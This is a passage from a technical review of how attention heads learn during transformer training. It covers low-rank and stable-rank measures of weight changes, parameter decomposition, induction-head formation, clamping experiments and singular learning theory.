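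In an experiment where one token made up 75% of the data, attention from all tokens to that token increased between steps 350 and 550. After that, the rarer tokens attended to it less. On WikiText, attention from the word "continue" moved to the very common whitespace token, spread out again and finally settled on "continue" itself. In the reduced model with balanced, aligned factors, each component only grows towards its final value, so the model can't describe a head that learns a pattern and later loses it, however well it fits the first drop. Chen and colleagues solve the stages only for a single layer with one head, and their experiments on natural text use the same simple architecture.

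Even the final QK matrix depends on how fast the surrounding weights learn. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, a six-layer model learned to answer questions about short passages. When the learning rate of its query and key weights was 20 times higher, the share of examples with strong attention on the relevant tokens rose from about 13% to 43%, while its score hardly changed (56.1 against 56.9). One-layer models trained on two other tasks, with multipliers of 30 and 100, gave similar results. If the OV matrix learns quickly, the model can answer correctly with diffuse attention, so training does little to sharpen it. The target $M^*$ therefore depends on the training run as well as the task.

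In a model with several layers, each head learns alongside other heads that are still learning. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) identifies only two earlier theoretical studies of training in multilayer softmax attention, and both train one layer at a time.

### Applying an exact solution to nonlinear transformers

Mainali and Teixeira use the linear solution to choose what to measure in ordinary transformers, rather than adding the missing parts to their equations. One of their measures is effective rank, which they compute by dividing the singular values by their sum and taking the exponential of the entropy of the result. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while 3 and 1 give about 1.75. If a head learns its strongest direction first, the effective rank should dip and then recover as the weaker directions grow. They also recompute it without the directions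 learned earliest, to make later dips easier to see.

They applied these measures to attention-only transformers with softmax and one to four layers. In the models with at least two layers, the effective rank dipped around the time in-context learning appeared, especially in the QK matrices. The one-layer model, which can't do the task, had no dip. The linear solution would suggest this pattern, but the comparison involves only a few models, and the solution didn't predict the timing or depth of the dips. A change in rank could also accompany in-context learning for some other reason.

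Their second measure, which tracks directions, is the smallest distance between the final matrix $M(\infty)$ and any matrix of the form $A\,M(t)$. If $M(t)$ is invertible, some $A$ makes this distance zero, so the measure is informative only because a head's matrices have limited rank. In the attention-only models, the distance settled early, often before in-context learning appeared. In a transformer that grokked modular arithmetic, it settled only when the test loss fell, long after the training loss had fallen.

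Mainali and Teixeira suggest that grokking may be slow because the network takes a long time to find the right directions. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but their exact solution doesn't test it, because it assumes the directions are correct from the start.

The table sets out how each simplification affects the predictions and how good the evidence is.

| Simplification | What changes without it | Strength of evidence |
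|---|---|---|
| Merged query and key weights | One drop can become several, and the wait depends more on the starting size | Strong for linear attention; one small experiment with softmax |
| Equal curvature | Directions with small final singular values can come first | Follows from the equations for linear attention; untested in language models |
| No softmax | The OV matrix can learn first if averaging helps; attention keeps sharpening late in training | Good for simple models; the effect on plateaus depends on the task |
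| Very small starting weights | Plateaus shorten and eventually disappear | Strong; theory and experiments agree |
| Gradient flow instead of Adam | Saddles delay training less; a full-rank plateau may return | Good for escape from saddles; only informal runs for the full-rank plateau |
| Gradient flow instead of Muon | Heads learn together | Proof for a simplified Muon with aligned weights; one small softmax experiment |
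| Squared loss | The slow start remains, but weights may never settle | Proof for balanced factors; informal runs for plateaus |
| No weight decay | Small components arrive later or never | Exact for balanced factors under gradient flow; doesn't carry over to AdamW |
| Frozen surroundings | The QK matrix starts late, and its target can move | Theory for one layer; experiments on small models, some with natural text |

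## Looking for the predicted low-rank structure in trained transformers

If an attention head learns like the reduced model, its QK and OV matrices should acquire their important directions a few at a time. Researchers can test this by saving the head's weights throughout training and computing the singular values of both matrices. In the reduced model, a singular value that ends at 3 reaches half its final size well before one that ends at 1. In a matrix that gradient descent adjusts directly, both reach half their final size at the same time. Seeing this second pattern in a head whose singular values end at very different sizes would be evidence against the analogy. The absence of a visible drop in the loss would be weaker evidence, because a language model has many heads and one head's effect on the total loss may be too small to see.

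### Which matrix should have low rank

The architecture imposes some low-rank structure before training starts. GPT-2 Small has a model width of 768 and a head width of 64, so each head's QK matrix has rank at most 64 regardless of training.

The rank of the final weights isn't a good test either, because those weights still include their random starting values. Adding a rank-1 matrix to another matrix lowers its rank by at most one. If a head's QK matrix starts out random with rank 128 and the head learns a single direction, the matrix will still have a rank of at least 127.

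Training changes the matrix by $\Delta M(t) = M(t) - M(0)$. The reduced model starts so close to zero that $M(t)$ and $\Delta M(t)$ are almost equal. Practical networks start from larger weights, so looking for the predicted low-rank structure in $\Delta M(t)$ is a fairer test than looking for it in $M(t)$.

### Stable rank

Training on real data moves every singular value at least slightly, so the exact rank of the change is usually as high as it can be. Researchers need a measure that gives less weight to small singular values. A common choice is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value:

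$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4, but its stable rank is (100 + 1 + 1 + 1)/100 = 1.03. The entropy-based effective rank from the previous section is about 2.2 for the same matrix. Stable rank equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

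The stable rank of the weights and the stable rank of their change can move in opposite directions. For example, a matrix might start with 100 singular values of 1, and training might increase first one and then another to 10 without changing the singular vectors.

| Stage | Rank of the weights | Stable rank of the weights | Stable rank of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | undefined |
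| One direction learned | 100 | 1.99 | 1 |
| Two directions learned | 100 | 2.98 | 2 |

Stable rank is a poor way to count learned directions if they differ in size. If a head has learned two directions with singular values of 2 and then learns a third with a singular value of 10, the stable rank of its change falls from 2 to 1.08, although the rank rises from 2 to 3. Anyone testing for one-at-a-time learning should plot the singular values as well.

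A stable rank also means little without a comparison, since even a large square matrix of random numbers has a stable rank of only about a quarter of its width. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured how fine-tuning on instructions changed the weight matrices of a language model with half a billion parameters. Measured by the number of singular values above 1% of the largest, the change had 97% of full rank, close to the 99.6% of pure noise. Its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both results are correct, because the change had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Storage precision also affects the measurement. In Altaf's first runs, which kept the weights in a 16-bit format, rounding left 77–98% of them unchanged, and the measured update was an artefact.

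### Gradual rank growth in vision transformers and GPT-2

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) combines a theorem about simplified transformers with measurements of ordinary ones. The theorem allows softmax, several layers and many heads, but it requires every query, key, value and output matrix to be diagonal. The diagonal entries must start at a tiny size $\alpha$, and gradient flow trains only the attention weights.

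Each diagonal entry of a QK or OV matrix is then a product of two numbers, $u$ and $v$, which obey

$$\frac{du}{dt} = g\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = g\,u.$$

These are the two-factor equations of the reduced model, except that the signal $g$ now depends on the whole network and its data instead of a fixed target. While the weights are tiny, $g$ hardly changes and each product grows exponentially. The entry with the largest $|g|$ becomes noticeable first, after a time of about $\log(1/\alpha)/|g|$. The loss then drops quickly, and training settles near another saddle until the next entry becomes noticeable. In each stage, at most one QK or OV matrix in the whole network increases in rank, and its rank increases by at most one. An OV entry has to grow first, since the QK entries get no signal while the OV matrix is zero.

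This extends greedy low-rank learning to a nonlinear network, but the diagonal matrices fix the possible directions in advance, so the theorem does not cover how training finds the right ones. It also excludes ReLU and any loss that keeps pushing the weights towards infinity, as cross-entropy can. Boix-Adserà and colleagues assume without proof that the points where training pauses are stable with respect to the weights already in use. They checked this assumption by training one diagonal head to imitate another. When they disturbed the weights during a plateau, training soon brought them back. Steps in the loss were visible at $\alpha = 0.01$ and became sharper as $\alpha$ shrank to $10^{-32}$.

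Their larger experiments drop both the diagonal matrices and the tiny starting weights. They trained vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and GPT-2 on Wikitext-103. They trained all layers using cross-entropy loss, Adam and the usual starting weights. The stable rank of the change in the QK and OV matrices rose gradually during training but stayed low compared with that of the starting matrices, which serve as a noise baseline because they are random and have the same shape. Vision transformers trained with SGD behaved similarly.

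On CIFAR-10, which has only ten image classes, the change had extremely low rank, but its rank grew less than on ImageNet, which made the gradual increase harder to see. This result could come from a task that needs few directions or from a network that learned all its few directions at once.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the mechanism on CIFAR-10 by scaling the initial weights by different factors. As the reduced model predicts, smaller initial weights led to weight changes of lower stable rank, and the directions appeared more clearly one after another.

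The theorem predicts that rank rises in steps, but the experiments showed a gradual rise. The stable-rank curves are averages over all the heads in a layer, which would hide steps that individual heads took at different times. Larger starting weights would also blur the steps. The experiments also did not match increases in rank with drops in the loss, so they show that the change has roughly the predicted structure but not that this structure causes any plateau.

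Yu and Wu reported in 2023 that the weights of trained transformers are not low-rank, but this does not necessarily contradict the results above. Boix-Adserà and colleagues reply that they measured the change in weights during training, while Yu and Wu's matrices also included the random initial weights. Later work on full weights is consistent with this reply. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) describes weight matrices as typically full-rank or nearly so during pretraining. *Logic Before Language* (2026) found that the stable rank of full attention weights dropped sharply early in training and then levelled off. In the worked example above, the stable rank of the weights also drops sharply when the first direction grows, while the stable rank of the change starts at 1 and rises.

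Full weights can still show when each part of a head stops changing. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) tracked the singular values of transformers with and without MLP layers, at sizes of up to 87 million parameters. The query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training, while the matrices that carry content kept gaining stable rank. Without MLPs, this gain shifted to the heads' output matrices. In *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, the value weights start changing before the query and key weights, which is consistent with this result because a matrix that starts late can still finish early. However, the reduced model of a QK matrix treats the OV matrix as finished from the first step. For much of training in these attention-only models, it would be more accurate to treat the QK matrix as finished and the OV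 matrix as still changing.

### How many directions one computation uses

The reduced model also assumes that the target circuit needs only a few directions. A head could easily have a high-rank change because it does several jobs, each using only one or two directions.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for such jobs inside GPT-2 Small. They split every QK, OV and MLP matrix into its singular directions and gave each direction a scaling factor between 0 and 1. They then trained these factors to turn down as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions on one task the same. On a task that involves continuing sentences like "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with the right name, about 9% of the directions were enough to match the full model's answer 77% of the time. On a pronoun task, 3% of the directions gave 86% agreement.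 On a task about choosing a larger number, 5% gave only 33% agreement, which makes it hard to accept the paper's description of the impact of turning down directions as minimal.

The directions that mattered often did not have the largest singular values. Keeping those with the largest values reproduced the model's predictions much less accurately than keeping the ones the dials selected. In one head important for the name task, the largest direction responded to the first token of any text, the seventh separated names from action words, and the 28th picked out names. A target matrix $M^*$ taken from this head would mix these functions, and a squared-distance loss would put the most weight on the first-token direction. Singular directions also have to be perpendicular, but a network need not arrange its computations that way.

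Parameter decomposition avoids this restriction. It splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original, chosen so that each input needs as few of them as possible. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used a lot of memory because every part was as large as the whole network, and it worked only for a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead uses rank-1 parts, each belonging to a single weight matrix. A small auxiliary network predicts which parts each input needs, and training removes random amounts of the others to check that the output stays the same. A matrix can have more parts than its rank, since networks can store more features than they have dimensions. The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models.

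Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, split the weight matrices of a two-layer transformer into rank-1 parts. The model had learned a simple induction task, in which it had to find the earlier copy of a special marker token and output the token that followed it. The query and key matrices in both layers needed one part each, as did the first layer's value matrix. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, probably because it has to convey which of 128 tokens followed the marker. The rank-1 result for the query and key matrices is less impressive than it sounds, because this induction head only has to look for one marker, while an ordinary one has to match any token in the vocabulary. The decomposition also reproduced the first layer's attention pattern rather poorly, even though it reproduced the final output almost exactly.

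Christensen and Smith also tried the method on GPT-2 Small, but only for two sentences about athletes. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using a broad sample of text. They changed the method to remove the supposedly unneeded parts in the most damaging combinations it could find. The model used about 10,000 parts in total and 205 on an average token. The method makes every part rank-1 by design, so the evidence for low-rank structure is how few parts the model needs. That number stayed about the same when they repeated the decomposition with the limit on parts set from half to four times the original.

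In the second layer's attention, the counts were as follows.

| Matrix, covering all six heads | Parts in use | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 15 | 768 |
| Key | 48 | 768 |
| Value | 226 | 768 |
| Output | 97 | 768 |

If only these parts matter, no QK matrix in the layer has more than 15 useful directions, although the head width of 128 would allow many more. This supports a low-rank target strongly on the QK side and more weakly on the OV side, the same asymmetry that Christensen and Smith found. But 15 is probably too low. When the model ran with only the parts judged necessary for each token, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had first reached about 12% of the way through training. The damaging combinations found by a longer search also changed its predictions drastically. This layer also used far fewer parts than any other.

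The same decomposition raises a problem for any toy model of a single head. Most query and key parts were spread over several heads. One query part and one key part together made several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the query part greatly reduced that attention. The target circuit was therefore a pair of directions shared between heads rather than one head's QK matrix. The model also rotates queries and keys by position, as many language models do, so each head has a slightly different QK matrix for every distance between tokens, while the reduced model has a single QK matrix for all distances.

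Whether the method works on larger models is disputed. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that on larger models the parts it produces are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing. All of these decompositions describe fully trained networks, so they can show that a circuit uses few directions but not the order in which it learned them.

### Other explanations for the same growth

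Weight decay can produce low rank without any saddle. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) found small stable ranks in the weights of two released language models, Phi-2 and GPT-J, and showed in smaller networks that stronger weight decay lowers the stable rank. Weight decay could therefore explain low rank in many released models, but it can't explain the results of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, who didn't use it.

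Boix-Adserà and colleagues cite two other theories that predict rank will grow over time. Zhao and colleagues found gradual rank growth in the MLP layers of transformers and explained it with linear networks that start from ordinary weights, not tiny ones. Abbe and colleagues studied two-layer networks in which rank rises in steps because some parts of a task become learnable only after others. In that account, the order of the steps depends on the task's structure, so it could differ from the order of the singular values.

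Stable rank can grow without saddles or learning, because the sum of random rank-1 updates of equal size has a stable rank that rises steadily at first. Over thousands of steps, however, that sum would approach the stable rank of noise, and the changes in GPT-2 stayed far below that level.

Low stable rank is not distinctive either. Altaf fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text with the words in random order, and this produced the most concentrated weight changes of any data tested. The difference between two checkpoints with different starting points also had a stable rank 4.4 times below noise, about the same as for a real fine-tuning run. These measurements cover full weight matrices rather than single heads, and mostly fine-tuning rather than training from scratch, but they show that a change can easily look structured.

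The evidence from starting weights is harder to explain with these alternatives, since neither weight decay nor random updates would obviously lower the rank when training starts from smaller weights. A stronger test would track each singular value of the change in a single head's weights during the runs proposed earlier, which shrink only the starting query and key weights. This requires a head whose function is known and whose learning shows clearly in the loss, so induction heads are a natural choice.

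## Testing the analogy on induction heads

Researchers know what an induction head computes and can see it form in the loss of an ordinary language model. But an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, so the target circuit is both heads and the path between them.

### How the two heads work together

Take the text "Mrs Dursley met Mrs" and suppose that each word is one token. The circuit predicts "Dursley" as follows.

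1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies what it finds there. It adds a record of "Mrs" to the residual stream at "Dursley", and a record of "Dursley" at "met".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the final "Mrs" and compares it with keys built from these records. The best match is at "Dursley", which carries the record of "Mrs".
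3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "Dursley" from that position to the end of the text, which raises its score as the next token.

A one-layer transformer can't do this, because its attention score between the final "Mrs" and "Dursley" depends only on those two tokens and their positions, not on which token came before "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues also found signs of a different version in GPT-2. In this version, the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head attends one position later. A toy model of one version may therefore not describe the other.

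### The sudden change in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning in language models by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. At first, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 lower. The gap grew to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor the larger gap.

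The evidence that induction heads caused the improvement in in-context learning is much stronger for small models than for large ones. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. For small models with MLPs, they considered the same experiment only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They did not remove heads from their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they had only 14 or 15 saved checkpoints of each. The evidence for these models is mainly that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved. As they point out, other heads that combine information across layers might form during the same period and account for part of the improvement.

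One of their experiments bears on why the circuit forms late. They changed the architecture so that each key became a trainable mixture of the current and previous tokens' keys, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. This is what we would expect if the circuit forms late because it needs several parts, since the change supplied one of them.

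### Clamping parts of the circuit

Singh and colleagues designed their 2024 experiments to supply each part separately. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two images again. The network had to output that image's label. Labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network could only get the answer from earlier in the same sequence.

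Random guessing among the five possible labels would be right 20% of the time. On the plateau the network was right 50% of the time, because it had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not which one was correct. Some head must therefore have been copying labels. The plateau differs from the toy model's saddle, where every vector is zero and the model has learned nothing. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) describes something closer to the plateau in a related task, predicting each token from the few before it. It shows that solutions using too few earlier tokens are nearly stationary points of the loss, so training can slow down near a partial solution.

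The toy model learns three vectors with the loss

$$L(a,b,c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2,$$

where stars mark the target vectors. Under gradient flow, the first vector obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (b \cdot b^*)(c \cdot c^*)\,a^* - \|b\|^2\|c\|^2\,a.$$

The signal pulling $a$ towards its target is proportional to how well $b$ and $c$ already match theirs. If the targets have length 1, fixing $b$ and $c$ at theirs reduces the equation to $da/dt = a^* - a$, so $a$ approaches its target exponentially, without a plateau. Fixing only $c$ leaves two interacting vectors and a shorter plateau, consistent with the earlier solutions for two and three factors.

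Clamping does the same thing to the transformer by holding selected activations at their ideal values from the first step of training. For example, Singh and colleagues clamped a previous-token head's attention by setting its weight on the previous token to 1.

The first experiment fixed the first layer's weights at values from a trained network. The second layer learned much faster when those weights came from a network with the same random initialisation than when they came from a different one. Both versions of the first layer worked, but they wrote their results in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer had to learn which directions to read. The reduced model also freezes its surroundings at trained values, so the predicted wait could depend on which trained network supplied them.

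The main experiments left only the strongest second-layer head active. In the table, "matching" means the induction head finds the right position, and "label copying" means it carries the label to the output.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention of one first-layer head | First-layer copying, matching, label copying | Similar plateau and drop |
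| First-layer attention and copying | Matching, label copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| Label copying | First layer, matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| First layer and label copying | Matching | Closer to exponential |
| First layer and matching | Label copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three sub-circuits interact: the first layer, matching and label copying. The model learned matching and label copying quickly when each was the only part left to learn, so the delay comes from having to learn them together with the other parts. This counts against the simpler explanation that one slow part delays the rest, because that part would still take a long time to learn after the others had been supplied.

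The evidence for exactly three sub-circuits is weaker. Singh and colleagues never clamped matching and label copying while leaving the first layer to learn, so they didn't show that the first layer learns smoothly on its own. They also gave the toy model three vectors because they had already found three sub-circuits, so the number was not a prediction. And some clamps make the task easier. The first-layer clamp, for instance, separates two pieces of information that would normally overlap in the residual stream.

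The smooth curve for label copying is a problem for a literal reading of the reduced model. A head copies labels through its OV matrix, and in the reduced model this matrix learns with a plateau when its starting weights are small. Singh and colleagues used Adam and did not deliberately make the starting weights tiny, and either choice could remove the plateau. In their experiments, the vectors in the toy model seem to correspond to whole sub-circuits rather than to individual weight matrices.

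Progress measures would not have shown the difference between the parts. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary training run, made matching perfect in each one and measured the loss. The resulting loss curve still dropped suddenly, although label copying developed smoothly when they clamped matching throughout training. In the ordinary run, label copying had received a weak training signal until matching improved, and correcting the matching afterwards couldn't undo that. The toy model behaves the same way.

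Clamping also helped explain how the data affect the delay. Increasing the number of image classes or labels delayed the drop. With the other parts clamped, more classes slowed matching but not label copying, while more labels slowed label copying but not matching. These results mostly held across five random initialisations.

The full network had more redundancy than the toy model. Removing its strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the other heads compensated. Each second-layer head could learn the task when it was the only one active, but more slowly than all eight together. The toy model also learns sooner when it has more columns than it needs, but we can't tell from Singh and colleagues' comparison whether the cause is the same.

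### A model with two attention parameters

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) explains a similar drop without requiring every part to start near zero. The task has $N$ item–label pairs followed by a query, and $M$ possible labels. The full network has two single-head attention layers followed by an MLP that predicts the label. Reddy trains it with plain stochastic gradient descent.

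Reddy replaced the two heads with two numbers. One, $\beta$, sets how strongly each token attends to the previous one, and the other, $\alpha$, sets how strongly the query attends to tokens whose record matches it. With a trained MLP on top, this model reproduced both the sudden drop and the effects of changing the data. To study the loss landscape, Reddy then replaced the MLP with a third number, $\xi$, for how well the classifier recognises labels. The loss becomes

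$$\ell = \ln\!\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (M-N)e^{-z'}\right),$$

$$z = \xi\,\frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}, \qquad z' = \xi\,\frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N}, \qquad y = \alpha\,\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + N}.$$

The term with $z$ penalises confusing the correct label with others in the sequence, and the term with $z'$ penalises choosing a label that isn't there.

When all three numbers are zero, only $\xi$ has a nonzero slope, equal to $-(M-N)/(M(2N+1))$, or about −0.044 for 32 labels and 8 pairs. The classifier therefore first learns to pick any label that appears in the sequence. As $\xi$ grows, this easier strategy helps the classifier learn the harder one by strengthening the training signal for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Eventually the loss drops abruptly, at what Reddy calls a cliff.

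If every label appears in every sequence ($M = N$), the easy strategy is useless and the starting point becomes a saddle. Only two of six runs of the simplified attention model learned the task properly here, while the other four slowly settled on a worse solution. Reddy tested the same prediction in the full network, which reliably acquired in-context learning when $M > N$ but not when $M = N$.

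The formula also suggests that $\xi$ and $\alpha$ might both be negative in the worse solution. Near zero, $z$ is approximately $\xi\alpha/((N+1)(2N+1))$, so the loss falls if $\xi$ and $\alpha$ have the same sign. If both are negative, the query attends less to the correct label, and the classifier lowers a label's score when it receives attention. When there were only two possible labels and both appeared in every sequence, Singh and colleagues sometimes saw "anti-induction" heads, which attend to the wrong label so that the network can subtract it. This fits Reddy's formula, although neither paper makes the comparison.

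Reddy's model and the three-vector model make different predictions about starting weights. The three-vector model never learns if all its vectors start at exactly zero. Reddy's model can learn from zero when $M > N$, because $\xi$ has a nonzero gradient from the first step and softmax gives the previous token some attention even before training. One could shrink a transformer's starting weights to see whether the wait before learning keeps growing or levels off. The result would need careful interpretation, because each number in Reddy's model stands for a product of weight matrices that may have a saddle of its own.

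*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also reduces the loss landscape to two attention parameters. It finds a flat region near zero, a cliff where both parameters are around 1, and another flat region beyond it. The reduction assumes that the remaining weights adjust almost immediately, so it can't show what happens if they learn slowly.

### In-context learning that appears and fades

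An induction circuit can also lose its role after it forms. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a similar two-layer transformer on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each of 12,800 character classes kept the same label throughout training, and every sequence included another example from the query's class. The network could therefore either copy the label from the sequence or memorise each class's label.

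The network first copied labels from the sequence. It later changed to a hybrid strategy, in which it recognises the query's class from memory but still needs the correct label to appear somewhere in the sequence. Singh and colleagues told the strategies apart by swapping the two labels in a sequence. After the swap, a network that copies gives the swapped label, while one that uses the hybrid strategy gives the label it memorised. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, with the balance shifting towards the hybrid.

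Both strategies used the same second-layer heads, which hardly changed during this shift. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, those from after the initial plateau behaved almost as they had with their original weights. The main change was in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one.

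Sharing these heads helped in-context learning appear. When the labels changed at random, so that only copying worked, the network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when given the second-layer and output weights from the end of the earlier run. Since those weights might have kept traces of in-context learning, Singh and colleagues also took them from a network that could only ever use the hybrid strategy. Weights taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still worked, but earlier and later ones did not.

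Their toy model has four vectors and the loss

$$L = \left(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\right)\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \kappa\,\|a\otimes d\|^2.$$

The vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ make up the in-context learning strategy. The hybrid strategy uses $d$ in place of $a$ and shares $b$ and $c$, which represent the second layer. Because the two errors are multiplied, either strategy can lower the loss, while the last term makes $a$ and $d$ compete. A positive $\mu$ leaves some loss even when in-context learning is perfect, so the hybrid strategy eventually replaces it.

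Singh and colleagues gave $d$ 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each, which makes the hybrid strategy slower to learn, and set $\mu$ and $\kappa$ to 0.1. In-context learning appeared and then faded, as in the transformer. This is only modest evidence for the analogy, because they had chosen the terms to produce it. The toy model also matched the transformer in a small detail that they had not deliberately built in, which is more impressive. When in-context learning was almost complete, the hybrid strategy briefly got worse before improving again. Singh and colleagues went back to the transformer's loss curves and found a similar dip, which they could not fully explain.

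The toy model also led to a new experiment. If $\mu$ is zero, in-context learning is just as good in the long run, and it should persist because it forms first. To approximate this in the data, Singh and colleagues made the matching image in the sequence identical to the query, instead of a different drawing of the same character. This made the images easier to match without making the labels easier to memorise. In-context learning persisted in the two-layer transformer. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs, although it had not faded completely in that model even without the change.

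This prediction goes further than matching a known curve, but it was only qualitative. Someone could have guessed without the toy model that making copying easier would help it survive. A harder test would be to predict how similar the two images must be for in-context learning to persist.

### Transitions as changes in geometry

Singular learning theory offers another way to understand these transitions. It is a branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, measures how much the weights can vary near a minimum of the loss without raising the loss much. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, then for small $\varepsilon$, and ignoring a logarithmic factor, $V(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$.

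For two weights with loss $x^2 + y^2$, the low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is only $x^2$, $y$ can change freely and $\lambda = 1/2$. A lower coefficient means the weights can vary in more ways without affecting the loss, so the solution is simpler in this sense.

With $n$ training examples, Bayesian inference favours the solution with the smallest value of approximately $nL + \lambda\ln n$, where $L$ is the solution's loss and the coefficient $\lambda$ measures its complexity. If one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a coefficient 50 higher, the simpler solution is favoured until about 54,500 examples, and the more accurate one after that. This produces a sudden change without any saddle or slow growth of weights. But gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and how closely the two correspond is an open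 question.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model.

| Training steps | What the model learned |
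|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads |

They found no significant change in a fifth stage. The heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read and write in shared directions during the second stage, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions.

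In online discussion, one critic argued that multi-part learning already explains these stages. The model can't learn three-token sequences until it uses information about position, and induction heads are of little use without previous-token heads, so each ability appears once the parts it depends on are in place. The critic also thought the stages were only roughly distinct, and expected the behaviours most important for safety to be spread over many weights and many small transitions.

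I find this reply persuasive as an account of the order of the stages.

It also makes predictions about clamping, which the Bayesian formula does not. But it doesn't explain why Hoogland and colleagues found that the coefficient fell while the previous-token heads were forming. By this measure, the model became simpler, whereas each transition adds complexity in the toy models and in saddle-to-saddle theory generally. Hoogland and colleagues note that the usual examples from singular learning theory don't explain the fall either.

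The coefficient may be more useful for finding transitions than for explaining them. Wang and colleagues estimated it for individual heads in the same kind of model and found that the curves grouped heads by function, separating induction heads from those that memorise common phrases. Two induction heads had nearly equal values on general text but different values on code, and the one with the higher value on code mattered more for patterns involving punctuation and special characters. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) likewise finds the induction circuit among the main patterns in a matrix of "susceptibilities", which describe how parts of a model respond to changes in the data.

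The theory defines the coefficient at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is probably not at one. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their estimates of it are accurate, though they expect the ranking of heads to be right. Hoogland and colleagues use the word "drives" in their title, but they leave it to future work to establish a causal link between the coefficient and the model's development. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

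### Predicting when induction heads form

A simple formula can predict the timing quite well without either theory. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with different batch sizes $B$ (sequences per update) and context sizes $C$ (tokens per sequence). They found that induction heads begin to form after about

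$$574{,}000 \times B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

training tokens, whatever the size of the model. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this is about 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986.

The formula is less accurate for Olsson and colleagues' small models, which were trained on about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per update. It predicts the change at roughly 370 million tokens, but the change began at around a billion. The models' contexts were longer than any used to fit the formula, and the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which could also have delayed the change.

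The toy models don't explain the effect of batch size. According to the formula, doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed by about 23%, but under gradient flow, batch size has no effect. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that larger batches improve the quality of each update. A toy model would need noisy gradients, and probably Adam, to reproduce the batch-size effect.

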